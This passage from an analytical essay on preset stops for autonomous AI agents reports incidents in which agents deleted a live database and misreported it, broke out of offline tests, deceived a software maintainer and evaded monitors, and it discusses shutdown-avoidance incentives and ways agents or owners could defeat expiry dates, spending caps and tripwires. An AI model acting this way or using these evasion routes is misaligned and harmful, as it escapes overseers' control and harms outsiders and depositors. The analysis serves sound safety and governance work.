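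A preset stop has gaps for the same reasons, and they are harder to fill. The parties to a contract can renegotiate it, and a court can interpret it, but a program in an enclave does only what its code specifies. Economists call the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open "residual control." If an agent's only preset stop is a tripwire, the agent in effect has that right, since it carries on in every case the tripwire doesn't cover. An expiry date reverses the default, because after that date the agent isn't allowed to do anything.

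Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) helps to explain when deciding in advance is worthwhile. A speed limit is a rule, because lawmakers decide beforehand which speeds are illegal, while a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard, because a court decides afterwards. Rules cost more to write but less to apply. If a good rule costs $10,000 to work out and almost nothing to apply, and judging each case under a standard costs $5, the rule is cheaper only if it will cover more than 2,000 cases.

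By this reasoning, tripwires suit frequent, similar events, such as payments to unapproved addresses. Disasters are rare and differ from one another, so it makes more sense to judge each one as it happens, which normally requires a person who can stop the agent while it is running.

Language models weaken this conclusion, because they can apply a standard with little effort. A designer can write "stop the agent if it acts outside its assigned task" into a preset stop and have a second model judge each action. The designer then doesn't have to list the forbidden actions, but the second model still has to recognise them. In Anthropic's trials, its monitors never caught as many as half of the simulated attacks, which shows how hard this can be.

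### Limits that need no forecast

The second step of the objection is the weakest, because a designer can set an expiry date or a spending cap without anticipating any particular failure. The designer only has to decide how much exposure is tolerable. A rule that closed the vending business once it had lost $200 would have worked whether the money was spent on cubes, a console or fish.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, adopted a similar principle after an incident in its own tests. AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm from the models inside it "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

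General limits are also useful when a designer is wrong about the agent's surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the open internet. A designer who believed those instructions would have seen no reason to write a tripwire for attacks on outsiders, but a time limit would still have applied.

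One of the four cases dates from January 2026, but nobody noticed it until August. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed the set that contained this case. The expected-harm formula for expiry dates assumes this kind of unnoticed failure, and a long-running agent with the same fault could have kept causing harm for months.

A broad enough tripwire also needs little foresight, but it will fire constantly. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and closer review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Used as a tripwire, the first stage would have fired more than two million times for each serious incident. Anthropic made the search broad on purpose, and a designer could narrow it, but only by deciding which signs to ignore.

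A general limit has to cover the whole system, not just its parts. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a chain of steps in which a later step can send faulty work back to an earlier one. Each return gives the earlier step a fresh allowance of attempts. If every step has its own allowance of returns, two steps can send work back to each other for ever without either running out. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the system must stop if all the steps share a single allowance of R returns and two further conditions hold. The maximum number of attempts is then R + 1 times what it would be without returns. With five steps, three attempts per step and two returns, the maximum is 5 × 3 × 3 = 45.

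General limits do little about harm that happens fast, takes few resources and is irreversible, such as deleting a database. The usual fallback is to undo the damage, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

Choosing a general limit still requires a forecast of how much harm the agent can do in a day. An operator may allow a seven-day run because the agent has no internet access and can't hurt anyone outside. If the agent gets out, or finds a password that gives it new powers, a week is far too long.

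### Four recorded failures

Four incidents give some idea of which conditions would have fired in practice.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing. It also reported that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

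Lemkin had the foresight to forbid any changes, but he did so only in instructions to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced them. A program that refused every change to the live database during the freeze would have prevented the deletion without stopping the agent. When one action can do all the damage, blocking that action is better than stopping the agent afterwards.

**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a security test in which each was supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been communicating with one another since May, and in late May an internal team noticed this and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to unusual activity in an earlier run of the test. They investigated, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After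 an outage in early July, security staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and then began stopping the tests.

This was partly a failure of coverage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already monitored the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. The most useful tripwire would also have been easy to think of in advance, because any contact with the internet during a test that is supposed to run offline is a breach, whatever the agent is trying to achieve. But a monitor that saw only the agents' own connections would have missed how they got out, so the enforcer would have had to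 watch indirect routes too.

If the alarm of 27 June had ended the run automatically, nobody could have decided to let it continue. The stop that OpenAI is now building ends a test if paged staff don't respond, so it would not have fired that day, when staff did respond. Even a stop triggered by the alarm itself would have left OpenAI free to start new runs, as it did on 7 July.

The agents had a form of spending limit, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some had budgets large enough to run for many days, and that messages from agents whose runs had ended remained available to others. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why the agents stopped, so the fall isn't evidence that the budgets worked.

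Smaller budgets would probably have helped, though. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the unauthorised communication. Many of them were stuck. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. The expected-harm formula assumes that an agent is equally likely to start failing at any time. If failure becomes more likely the longer an agent is stuck, a short limit on each task prevents more harm than the formula implies.

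Later the same month, agents in an AISI security test acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in ten of 122 runs. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive one of its maintainers, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

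This case fits the objection best. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It did not anticipate behaviour this severe and had not told the agents to avoid it. The first actions happened on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

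A monitor that judged the agent by its stated reasons might still have missed it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results with other companies' models, and warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A tripwire should therefore depend on what the agent does, such as contacting a stranger, and not on how it justifies doing so.

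In the fourth case, two agents kept asking each other for clarification in a loop that reportedly cost $47,000.

The table tests each incident against an expiry date seven days after launch, a spending cap somewhat above the agent's normal costs, a tripwire a designer could have written beforehand, and a dead man's switch that triggers after three days without a daily heartbeat. The two marked verdicts rest on assessments by the organisations involved. The other fourteen are inferences from the published accounts.

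| Incident | Expiry date | Spending cap | Tripwire | Dead man's switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | No protection, since one action did the damage | Would not have fired, since deletion costs almost nothing | Before the harm, if it guarded the live database | Would not have fired, since the user was present |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | After the harm | Uncertain, since some budgets lasted for days | More than a day before the harm, with the monitoring OpenAI has since installed (OpenAI's assessment) | Would not have fired, since staff were running the tests |
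| AISI test | Would not have fired before staff ended the runs | Probably would not have fired, since nothing suggests unusual spending | Possibly sooner than the actual alarm, with monitoring designed for the test (AISI's assessment) | Would not have fired, since staff were running the tests |
| Retry loop | Partway through the loss | Partway through the loss, at the cap | Early in the loss, if it counted repeated requests | Would not have fired, since the team was still at work |

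The tripwires look best, but they were written with hindsight, and OpenAI acknowledges that "Future incidents may not resemble this one". The general limits did not rely on hindsight, and at these settings they reduced the loss only in the retry loop. Shorter limits would have done better. A one-day limit would have ended the first agents in the OpenAI test before the break-in, although agents launched later could have picked up their messages.

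The dead man's switch would not have fired in any of the four cases. This is weak evidence against it, because the switch is meant to catch agents whose owners have disappeared, and those owners don't publish incident reports. All four systems had people in charge who could investigate afterwards. Four cases are also far too few to show how often each condition works.

Still, the cases suggest that the objection puts too much weight on foresight. Lemkin had already forbidden changes to his database, and OpenAI had already decided that its agents should stay offline. Both rules described the breach well enough, but nothing enforced them by ending the run when the agent broke them. Only the AISI case depended mainly on behaviour that the people in charge had not expected. Even there, restricting the agents to a list of the outside services they needed would have blocked much of it, without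 anybody having to predict what they might do on the rest of the internet.

### When circumstances change after launch

A condition that was right at launch can be wrong a year later, for example because prices have changed. If the price of a model call fell by 90%, the same spending cap would allow ten times as many calls, and a fraudulent agent could send ten times as many emails. If prices rose, the cap would stop a healthy agent too early. A token limit avoids both problems, but it also becomes looser in practice as models do more with each token.

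A provider can also replace the model behind an interface without changing the agent's code, so the agent's attestation stays the same. Conditions that suited the old model may not suit the new one. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

An agent's failure rate also depends on its instructions and the software around the model. After its incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. A failure rate a hundred times higher makes the best lifetime ten times shorter under the earlier formula. An operator who measured an agent's reliability in one setting and then changed its instructions could therefore set a badly wrong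 expiry date.

One remedy is a tripwire that stops the agent if its model changes. When the model runs inside the enclave, the code can check it against an exact hash. When a company serves the model from outside, the agent has to rely on the company's version label, and it will stop permanently when the company retires that version. Stopping may be inconvenient, but it prevents the agent from continuing under kill conditions that nobody has tested with the new model.

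Laws can also change after a condition is written. The European Union's AI Act originally imposed its main duties on many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. If a developer had launched an agent in 2025 and set it to expire just before the original date to avoid breaking the law, the agent might have stopped 16 months earlier than necessary. An unexpected law that forbids the agent is worse, because the agent will keep running until one of its conditions fires.

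### Who may amend the conditions

An operator could deal with all these changes if the code allowed amendments, but whoever can amend a preset stop regains control of the agent. Someone who can change a spending cap can stop the agent at any time by cutting the cap to zero, or effectively remove the cap by raising it without limit. Someone who can move an expiry date can end the agent today or keep it running indefinitely.

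A designer can limit the operator's power over the daily cap by fixing a range. If the operator may set the cap anywhere between $50 and $200, they can adjust it to new prices but can't cut off the agent's money, and depositors can plan for a daily loss of at most $200. The code can instead tie the cap to a published price for computing, so that nobody has to approve each change. But whoever publishes that price can then move the cap, much as a large holder of a Spore.fun agent's token can push down the token's price.

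Another option is to announce amendments in public and delay them. Lending programs on Ethereum commonly handle changes to their own rules in this way. For an agent, it could work as follows:

1. The operator sends a signed amendment to a smart contract.
2. The contract publishes it and waits for a fixed period, such as 14 days.
3. Depositors who dislike the amendment withdraw their money.
4. When the period ends, the contract applies the new condition.

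The contract itself should enforce any condition on the money it holds. If the agent's enclave had to look up an amended cap, the machine's owner could hide the change by withholding the latest blocks.

The delay must give depositors enough time to notice the amendment and withdraw, or announcing it doesn't help them. As with a dead man's switch, it should also be longer than the agent takes to carry out a decision, so that the operator can't block individual rulings.

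The operator can still apply pressure by announcing a shutdown after an unwelcome ruling and cancelling it after a better one. Unlike a missed heartbeat, each announcement leaves a public record, so outsiders can see the pattern. Forbidding cancellation would make the threat less useful, because the operator could no longer withdraw it in return for a favourable ruling, but it would also prevent the operator from reversing a shutdown announced by honest mistake.

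If an agent is doing $1,000 of damage a day, a 14-day wait for a lower spending cap costs up to $14,000. Delaying only the amendments that loosen a condition, and letting those that tighten it take effect at once, could avoid this loss, but an operator who can immediately cut the cap to zero has a live stop again. A compromise is to let the operator halve the cap at once, no more than once in any 14-day period, and to delay any larger cut. If the damage is proportional to spending, this reduces the maximum loss to $7,000 while the agent keeps working.

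Short-lived agents have little need for amendments. If the delay before an amendment takes effect is longer than the time an agent has left, the amendment can never affect that agent and might as well go into the next launch. An operator who relaunches an agent every week can give each version an updated cap, model and expiry date, all fixed for that week and covered by attestation. Customers can read the new terms before they deal with the agent. Amendable conditions are worth their risks mainly for agents that are too expensive to interrupt, such as one in the middle of a job lasting several months.

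## How agents and adversaries avoid or trigger the conditions

People who can't amend a preset stop can still interfere with the input it measures. Some, such as the owner of the agent's machine or investors in its token, want the agent to run past its end, and the agent itself may have the same aim. Others, including competitors, people who owe it money, and traders betting against its token, want it to stop early. A designer has to protect the input against both groups.

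| Preset stop | Input to protect | How someone could prolong the agent | How someone could end it early | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The time | Slow the clock or hold back the signal | Push the clock forward | Several independent time sources, and no action without a recent answer |
| Sunset clause | The renewal decision | Mislead or pressure the reviewers | Prevent the review from taking place | Reviewers with no stake in the agent, and logs it can't edit |
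| Spending cap | The record of spending | Pay by a route the enforcer doesn't see | Make the agent waste its money | An enforcer with sole control of the key, and a separate allowance for strangers' requests |
| Tripwire | The observations | Act where the monitor doesn't look | Plant evidence, or provoke a breach | Evidence that neither the agent nor outsiders can write, and a freeze before deletion |
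| Dead man's switch | The heartbeat | Automate the signature or steal the key | Block the signal or falsely report a death | Several holders and routes, with receipts |

As with a lost time signal, if an agent stops when a condition's input is missing, a rival can shut it down by blocking that input. If the agent carries on instead, its owner can block the input to keep it running. Treating a missing log as a breach prevents checks from passing just because there is no data, but it is safe only if outsiders can't take the log offline.

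An adversary can trigger a spending cap by making the agent spend money. Suppose an agent shuts down once it has spent a lifetime total of $1,000, and it spends five cents answering each message from a stranger. A rival can shut it down by sending 20,000 messages, even though every payment is within the rules. If the agent may spend only $1 a day on strangers, the same attack takes almost three years. If it charges strangers five cents a message, the rival has to spend as much as the agent does.

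These defences work only if the enforcer is intact. In 2025, researchers broke current enclaves using physical access to the machine, which its owner has. The owner may also be the person who most wants the agent to continue. An owner who extracts the agent's keys can run a copy without the stop, and one who can also forge attestations can make the copy look genuine. Renting the machine from a company with no stake in the agent helps. An expiry date in the contract that holds the agent's money would still work if the enclave were broken.

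### Why an agent might avoid its end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) sets out the usual argument for why an agent would resist being shut down. An agent can't achieve most goals after it has shut down, so staying on is useful whatever its goal is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead".

An agent may also have a motive to trigger its own shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try either to prevent or to cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Suppose an agent values another week of running at 70 points and stopping now at 50. It gains by preventing the stop if it gives up fewer than 20 points to do so. If it instead values stopping at 90,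 it gains by causing the stop. It has no reason to interfere only when the two values are exactly equal, and a small change in its prospects would make them unequal.

With a preset stop, there is no operator to talk out of pressing a button. Agents and adversaries can still target the inputs in the table, and a published expiry date gives an agent its entire run to prepare.

A designer can weaken an agent's motive to run past its expiry date by giving it a goal that ends on that date, such as earning as much as possible before 30 June. The agent then gains nothing by running into July, unless it is unsure of the date. But such a goal conflicts with one remedy for cheating on the last day, which requires the agent to care about its successor's income in July.

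It is unclear how much this applies to present agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind the shutdown problem need more defence before they can support fears of an existential catastrophe. Some language models have acted to avoid shutdown in tests, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any record of an agent's work into such a test. A designer need not settle the question before putting the stop out of the agent's reach, because the owner and investors may want to defeat it whether or not the agent does.

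### Agents whose goal is to be shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Humans get useful work from such a system by putting obstacles between it and shutdown, then removing them once it has done some work. In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock. The system works for humans in exchange for access, but if it learns to hack well enough to break the lock, it opens the safe and shuts itself down. The goal therefore acts as a tripwire for a dangerous ability without anyone having to monitor for it.

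They see two further advantages in making shutdown a system's goal. The first is that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. It could be defined as computing use below some threshold, for instance, and trainers can reward a system for reaching it. The second is that a system that has shut down can't go on checking whether it succeeded. A system told to make a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep making and counting them, using more and more resources.

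The main objection to giving a system the goal of being shut down, which Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that it would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson imagine a system that is supposed to draw cute animals but draws disturbing pictures so that somebody will turn it off. They reply that this is a safe way to fail, because the designers can adjust the system and try again. The designers might, for example, respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown that leaves the system running with too little computing power to manipulate anyone. This reply works for pictures but is much weaker for an agent that could empty its depositors' accounts to get itself switched off, since trying again doesn't return their money.

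Training might also give a system a slightly different goal from the one intended. A system that learns to value pressing the button instead of shutting down has a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. One that regards all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none survives. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), which adds a second objective for a system that can't achieve shutdown, warns of similar destruction. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes the reverse problem, in which a system comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake and stays running to keep taking them.

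Sub-agents are a harder problem than Goldstein and Robinson suggest. A system that must produce paperclips to get shut down might build helpers that don't share its goal of shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson expect the system to give its helpers that goal, because it would worry, as human designers do, about building something that goes wrong. But a system that wants only to be shut down has little reason to care what its helpers do afterwards.

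Under the proposal, the agent would want to be shut down, so it would have no reason to delay its expiry date but would have a reason to set off every tripwire. If fraud sets off a tripwire, committing fraud may be the agent's quickest way to be shut down. A shutdown-seeking agent should therefore have only tripwires that it can set off harmlessly. Another of Goldstein and Robinson's examples meets this condition. It is a website that contains the shutdown procedure and that the agent can reach only by getting online.

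Soares and colleagues preferred to make the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. In the example above, an extra 20 points for being stopped would make stopping worth 70, the same as continuing. If the agent's prospects then improve to 80, it again prefers to continue, so the compensation has to be adjusted to match its expectations exactly. Goldstein and Robinson think this indifference would be considerably harder to build than a simple desire for shutdown.

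### The Parity wallet library

An outsider may be able to stop an agent by triggering its own stop mechanism. This happened on Ethereum in November 2017, when a stranger destroyed code that 587 wallets depended on. The wallets' maker, Parity Technologies, counted 513,774 frozen ether in a review quoted in Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago*. That ether was worth about $170 million at the price a week later.

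Each wallet was a very small contract that held the money and a list of owners. It passed requests to a shared library, which OpenZeppelin's *Parity Wallet Hack Reloaded* explains saved the cost of putting the full code on the blockchain for every wallet. Parity had made the library from an ordinary wallet contract, changing as little as possible to stay close to code that others had audited. The library therefore kept a function for registering owners and another for destroying the contract, which Parity said was meant for retiring a wallet. Nobody needed to retire the library while hundreds of wallets relied on it.

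Only a registered owner could call the destroy function in Parity's wallet library. In July, thieves had stolen $32 million in ether after making themselves the owners of other people's wallets, so Parity changed the registration function to reject any contract that already had an owner. But the library had no owner, because nobody had ever set it up as a wallet, so a stranger was able to register as its owner and destroy it. Each wallet was then passing its requests to an address with no code.

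A contributor had recommended a change in August, but Parity considered it a convenience and left it for a later update. The stranger's GitHub report, *anyone can kill your contract*, describes the destruction as an accident, but the founder of a company with about $1 million in a frozen wallet believed it was deliberate. Either way, the check on who could use the function had failed.

The destroy function was a live stop because it waited for an owner's command, but a preset stop can have the same two weaknesses. Someone may satisfy its condition in a way the designer never considered, and a shared component can end many agents at once. If a thousand agents check the same "closed" flag in one contract, anyone who can set that flag can end all of them.

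The ether is still frozen. In 2018, Ethereum's users voted down a plan to restore the library's code by changing Ethereum itself. *EIP-XXXX*, a newer proposal by supporters of the wallets' owners, would restore it the same way.

Leaving out every stop is also risky. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Smart Contracts Self-Destruct?*, describe how the DAO, an organisation run through smart contracts, lost 3.6 million ether in a 2016 attack. The attack lasted several days, and the organisation knew about it but could not stop the contract or move the money.

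They also surveyed 996 contract developers and received 88 replies. The most common reasons for leaving out a destroy function were that attackers might use it and that users might not trust an owner who could take their ether. But two thirds of respondents said they would destroy a contract and deploy a new version to fix a security hole or make an upgrade. With so few replies, these figures may not represent developers in general, but the fear of attackers matches what happened to Parity, and the fear of losing users' trust matches depositors' worries about live stops.

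A less destructive stop is less useful to an attacker. If Parity's stop function had just paused new payments until the owners chose a replacement library, the stranger who triggered it would have caused only a nuisance.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

A stop can also change behaviour before it fires if people can see that the threshold is near. Stock exchanges have studied this problem because many of them use circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too far.

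China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market on 1 January 2016. A move of 5% in the main index from the previous day's close halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% halted it for the rest of the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. After trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in less than seven minutes. On Thursday the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., and the market closed for the day about two minutes after it reopened. The regulator suspended the system from Friday, after four trading days.

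The regulator denied that the breaker was the main cause of the falls. But its statement, reported in Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which investors sell as the index approaches the limit because they fear being unable to sell after the halt, and so push it there faster. An investor who would otherwise have spread sales over the day sells everything at once, even at a bad price. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) thought that the two thresholds were too low and too close together.

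Studies of those four days mostly find some magnet effect but disagree about its form. In *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order-driven markets*, Xiang and Lu (2023) examined more than 30 million observations of individual shares and found that prices tended to fall further as the market neared a limit. The effect was stronger at the 7% threshold, where investors risked being unable to trade for the rest of the day.

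In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues used second-by-second data on contracts that track the index. As the index approached a circuit-breaker threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, but neither ordinary volatility nor the chance of a further fall increased. More traders wanted to trade at once, but the supply of offers to trade with them didn't grow. In a comparison period without the breaker, a large movement of the index didn't make jumps more likely.

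This comparison doesn't fully separate the breaker from other causes. Jian and colleagues say that no major economic news arrived during the four days, but Shine reported a sharp devaluation of the currency and fears that large shareholders would sell once a ban on their sales expired, which was due to happen soon. Evidence from other markets is also mixed. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) attributes this partly to how rarely whole markets hit their breakers, which means most studies have had to use limits on single shares or futures. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds, in both a model and market data, that volatility rises as the market nears a breaker. In the model, a breaker can still leave investors better off overall if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

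An agent with a published threshold could produce the same rush. Suppose an agent stops and freezes its accounts if deposits fall below $100,000, and they now stand at $110,000. A depositor with $5,000 has little to gain by waiting and could be locked out if others leave first. Three such withdrawals would trigger the stop, even if the agent had done nothing wrong. Spore.fun's rule about two weeks of falling market value may work similarly, since holders who expect the agent to stop have a reason to sell, which lowers the price further.

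Hiding the threshold would prevent the rush, but outsiders could no longer check when the agent will stop. A better remedy is to let depositors withdraw in full after the stop as well as before it, so they have no need to leave early. This doesn't help holders of a token whose value depends on the agent's survival.

An agent may also adjust its behaviour to stay below the threshold. If a tripwire fires after ten complaints in a week, an agent that knows the rule can keep provoking nine a week. A lifetime limit on complaints would eventually stop it, but would also shut down a good agent that served enough customers.

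### Copies that lose their stop

Agents that copy themselves can escape their stop conditions without any agent or person intending it. If a copying error or an edit removes the expiry date from one copy, that copy keeps running after the others stop, so it has more time to make further copies, which also lack the date.

Suppose a thousand agents each live for a week and make one copy before they expire, so the population stays constant. If one copy in 100,000 loses its expiry date, the chance of at least one such loss is about 1% a week and 40% a year. A copy without the date also makes one copy a week but doesn't expire, so its line doubles weekly. After ten weeks the line has 1,024 members and outnumbers the agents that still expire.

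Biologists have measured this kind of escape in microbes with engineered kill switches, meant to stop them from surviving outside a laboratory or a patient's gut. *Microbiome and Human Health* describes a 1987 switch that made bacteria produce a lethal protein unless the amino acid tryptophan suppressed it. In 2016, Chan and colleagues published a more elaborate switch, Deadman, which kills the bacteria when a particular chemical stops arriving, so the chemical serves as a heartbeat.

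Kill switches in engineered microbes are hard to maintain. *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes* attributes this to strong selection for mutants with broken switches, which survive and multiply. *Biocontainment efficacy redefined* says that an escape rate of zero may be impossible, and cites the US National Institutes of Health guideline of one cell in 100 million. At that rate, about 10,000 cells in a population of a trillion would survive.

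A later design adds a failsafe that kills cells whose first switch has failed. *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut* reports that fewer than one cell in ten billion escaped under laboratory conditions, compared with a guideline of one in a hundred million. After the bacteria passed through the guts of mice, the estimated rate was one in ten million, at least a thousand times the laboratory rate and ten times the guideline. An agent's stop mechanism may also work much better in its designer's tests than among customers and rivals.

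Escape rates also depend on what researchers count. *Towards the development of a CRISPR-Cas9 based kill switch for Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports that the field has no standard way to measure them. In one experiment described in *Microbiome-guided rhizosphere engineering for sustainable remediation of agricultural soil contaminants*, the escape rate was several orders of magnitude higher when researchers counted surviving genes instead of growing colonies. The switch had stopped the cells from multiplying but left much of their DNA intact. Similarly, a count of running agents misses saved copies and keys that somebody could use later.

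Agents should be much easier to contain than bacteria in two respects, so none of these rates can serve as an estimate for software. A computer can copy a program exactly and compare hashes to detect any change, whereas bacteria mutate at random as they divide. A few thousand agents also have far fewer chances for an accident than a trillion cells.

Autonomous agents are harder to contain than engineered cells because their stops can be removed deliberately. Two independent biological switches that each fail in one cell in 100,000 should both fail in only one in ten billion. But a person who can delete one stop from an agent's code can probably delete a second just as easily, and an agent that rewrites its own software might be able to do the same. Redundant stops help against such an editor only if they are in places the editor can't reach, such as a contract on a blockchain.

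Designers of biological kill switches sometimes target genes that the cell can't live without, because a mutant that loses such a gene dies anyway. An agent's designer can similarly tie the stop to something the agent needs. For example, an enclave can release the wallet key only to code with the original hash, so a copy with the stop removed can't use the wallet. The copy can still open a new wallet and earn its own money, unless customers and suppliers also check its attestation and refuse to deal with it.

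## What laws and policy proposals require

Legislators who want a way to stop AI systems have mostly asked for live stops, which let someone halt a system while it is running. An agent with only preset stops, which are fixed at launch, is designed without one. The best-known proposal for preset stops comes from a law professor and has no legal force.

### Zittrain's time to live

In July 2024, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard argued in the Atlantic for standard ways for agents to wind down after a set number of actions, amount of time or amount of impact. He was worried about agents that outlast anyone's interest in them. In a podcast that October (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*, 2024), he imagined someone paying $500 for a bot to make an enemy miserable wherever that person appears online, and the bot continuing after the customer has forgotten the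 grudge. He added that anyone can pay for ten years of computing in advance, and that it may then be hard even to find out where the agent is running.

Zittrain suggested that an agent should stop after a set number of steps "until it is reanimated through human intervention". This would work like a sunset clause, but with the limit set in steps instead of days. He modelled the idea on a rule that stops lost data from circling the internet endlessly. Each packet of data carries a number called its time to live, which every router lowers by one before forwarding the packet. The router that brings the number to zero discards the packet. Some agents could be allowed more steps than others, but each would carry a label stating its limit, so that an agent with a million steps would attract attention.

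An agent in an enclave could easily comply, and attestation would show that the label matched the code. Enforcing the limit on other agents is harder. A packet can't exceed its limit because every router on its path keeps count, and the routers' owners don't care whether it gets through. Nothing comparable counts an agent's steps. A company that serves a model could count an agent's calls, but the agent could switch to another company or run its own model. Steps also vary far more than hops between routers, since one step might read a web page and the next might empty an account. A limit on impact would be more useful, but there is no general unit for measuring it.

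The step limit is still only a proposal. Zittrain also wanted agents to carry something like a licence plate, so that the authorities could trace an agent's owner without the name being public. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* describes later work on similar ideas, including IDs for agents and governance modelled on the internet's architecture.

Another proposal from 2024 would put the stop in the hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence, as Axios reported. If the licences expired regularly, they would act as a dead man's switch. An agent on such a chip would stop unless the issuer renewed the chip's licence, even if the agent ran inside an enclave and its own code had no stop.

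### Article 36 of the EU's Data Act

Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, already requires a way to stop smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. Such a contract might release a factory's machine data to a repair firm as payments arrive. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains that the duties fall on vendors of applications that use these contracts and on people who deploy them for others. The contracts must have access controls, keep records of transactions and code, match the agreement they carry out, and allow safe termination or interruption. To meet the termination requirement, they must include a way to end the continued execution of transactions, and internal functions that can reset the contract or instruct it to stop.

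The article doesn't cover most of the agents described so far, because trading tokens or settling disputes does not carry out a data-sharing agreement. Even when an agent sells data through such a contract, the duty applies to the contract, so the agent in the enclave doesn't need its own live stop.

It is less clear whether a preset stop in the contract would be enough. Article 36 doesn't specify who must be able to give the instruction, or that it must be a person, and a contract that closes itself at a set block height does have a way to end its transactions. But "interruption" suggests a command more than a date, and one stated aim is to avoid accidental executions, which an expiry date months away would not prevent. A cautious vendor would add a function that lets a named party pause the contract but do nothing else to it.

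Blockchain companies objected to the rule while the EU was negotiating it in 2023. Contracts on public blockchains often have no owner, and people use them because nobody can interfere. A compulsory stop function gives somebody that power, and the loss of Parity's wallet library shows what can happen when a stranger gets it. The objection is strongest for contracts open to anyone and weak for private arrangements between companies. Firms in a data-sharing agreement usually know each other, so a shared pause function has little downside for them, and without one, a contract that runs by mistake may reveal trade secrets irreversibly.

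In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting the requirements as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. A draft opinion written for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) discusses the deletion. The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next step was negotiation with the Parliament, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Article 36 remains law unless those talks produce a final text that removes it. If it were removed, companies could still require stop functions in their own agreements.

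The EU's AI Act is more explicit about live stops. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to give human overseers, where appropriate and proportionate, a stop button or similar procedure for interrupting the system. An agent that did high-risk work, such as screening job applicants, would probably not comply if it had only preset stops. The EU has adopted this rule but has postponed the duties on high-risk systems.

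### The AI Kill Switch Act

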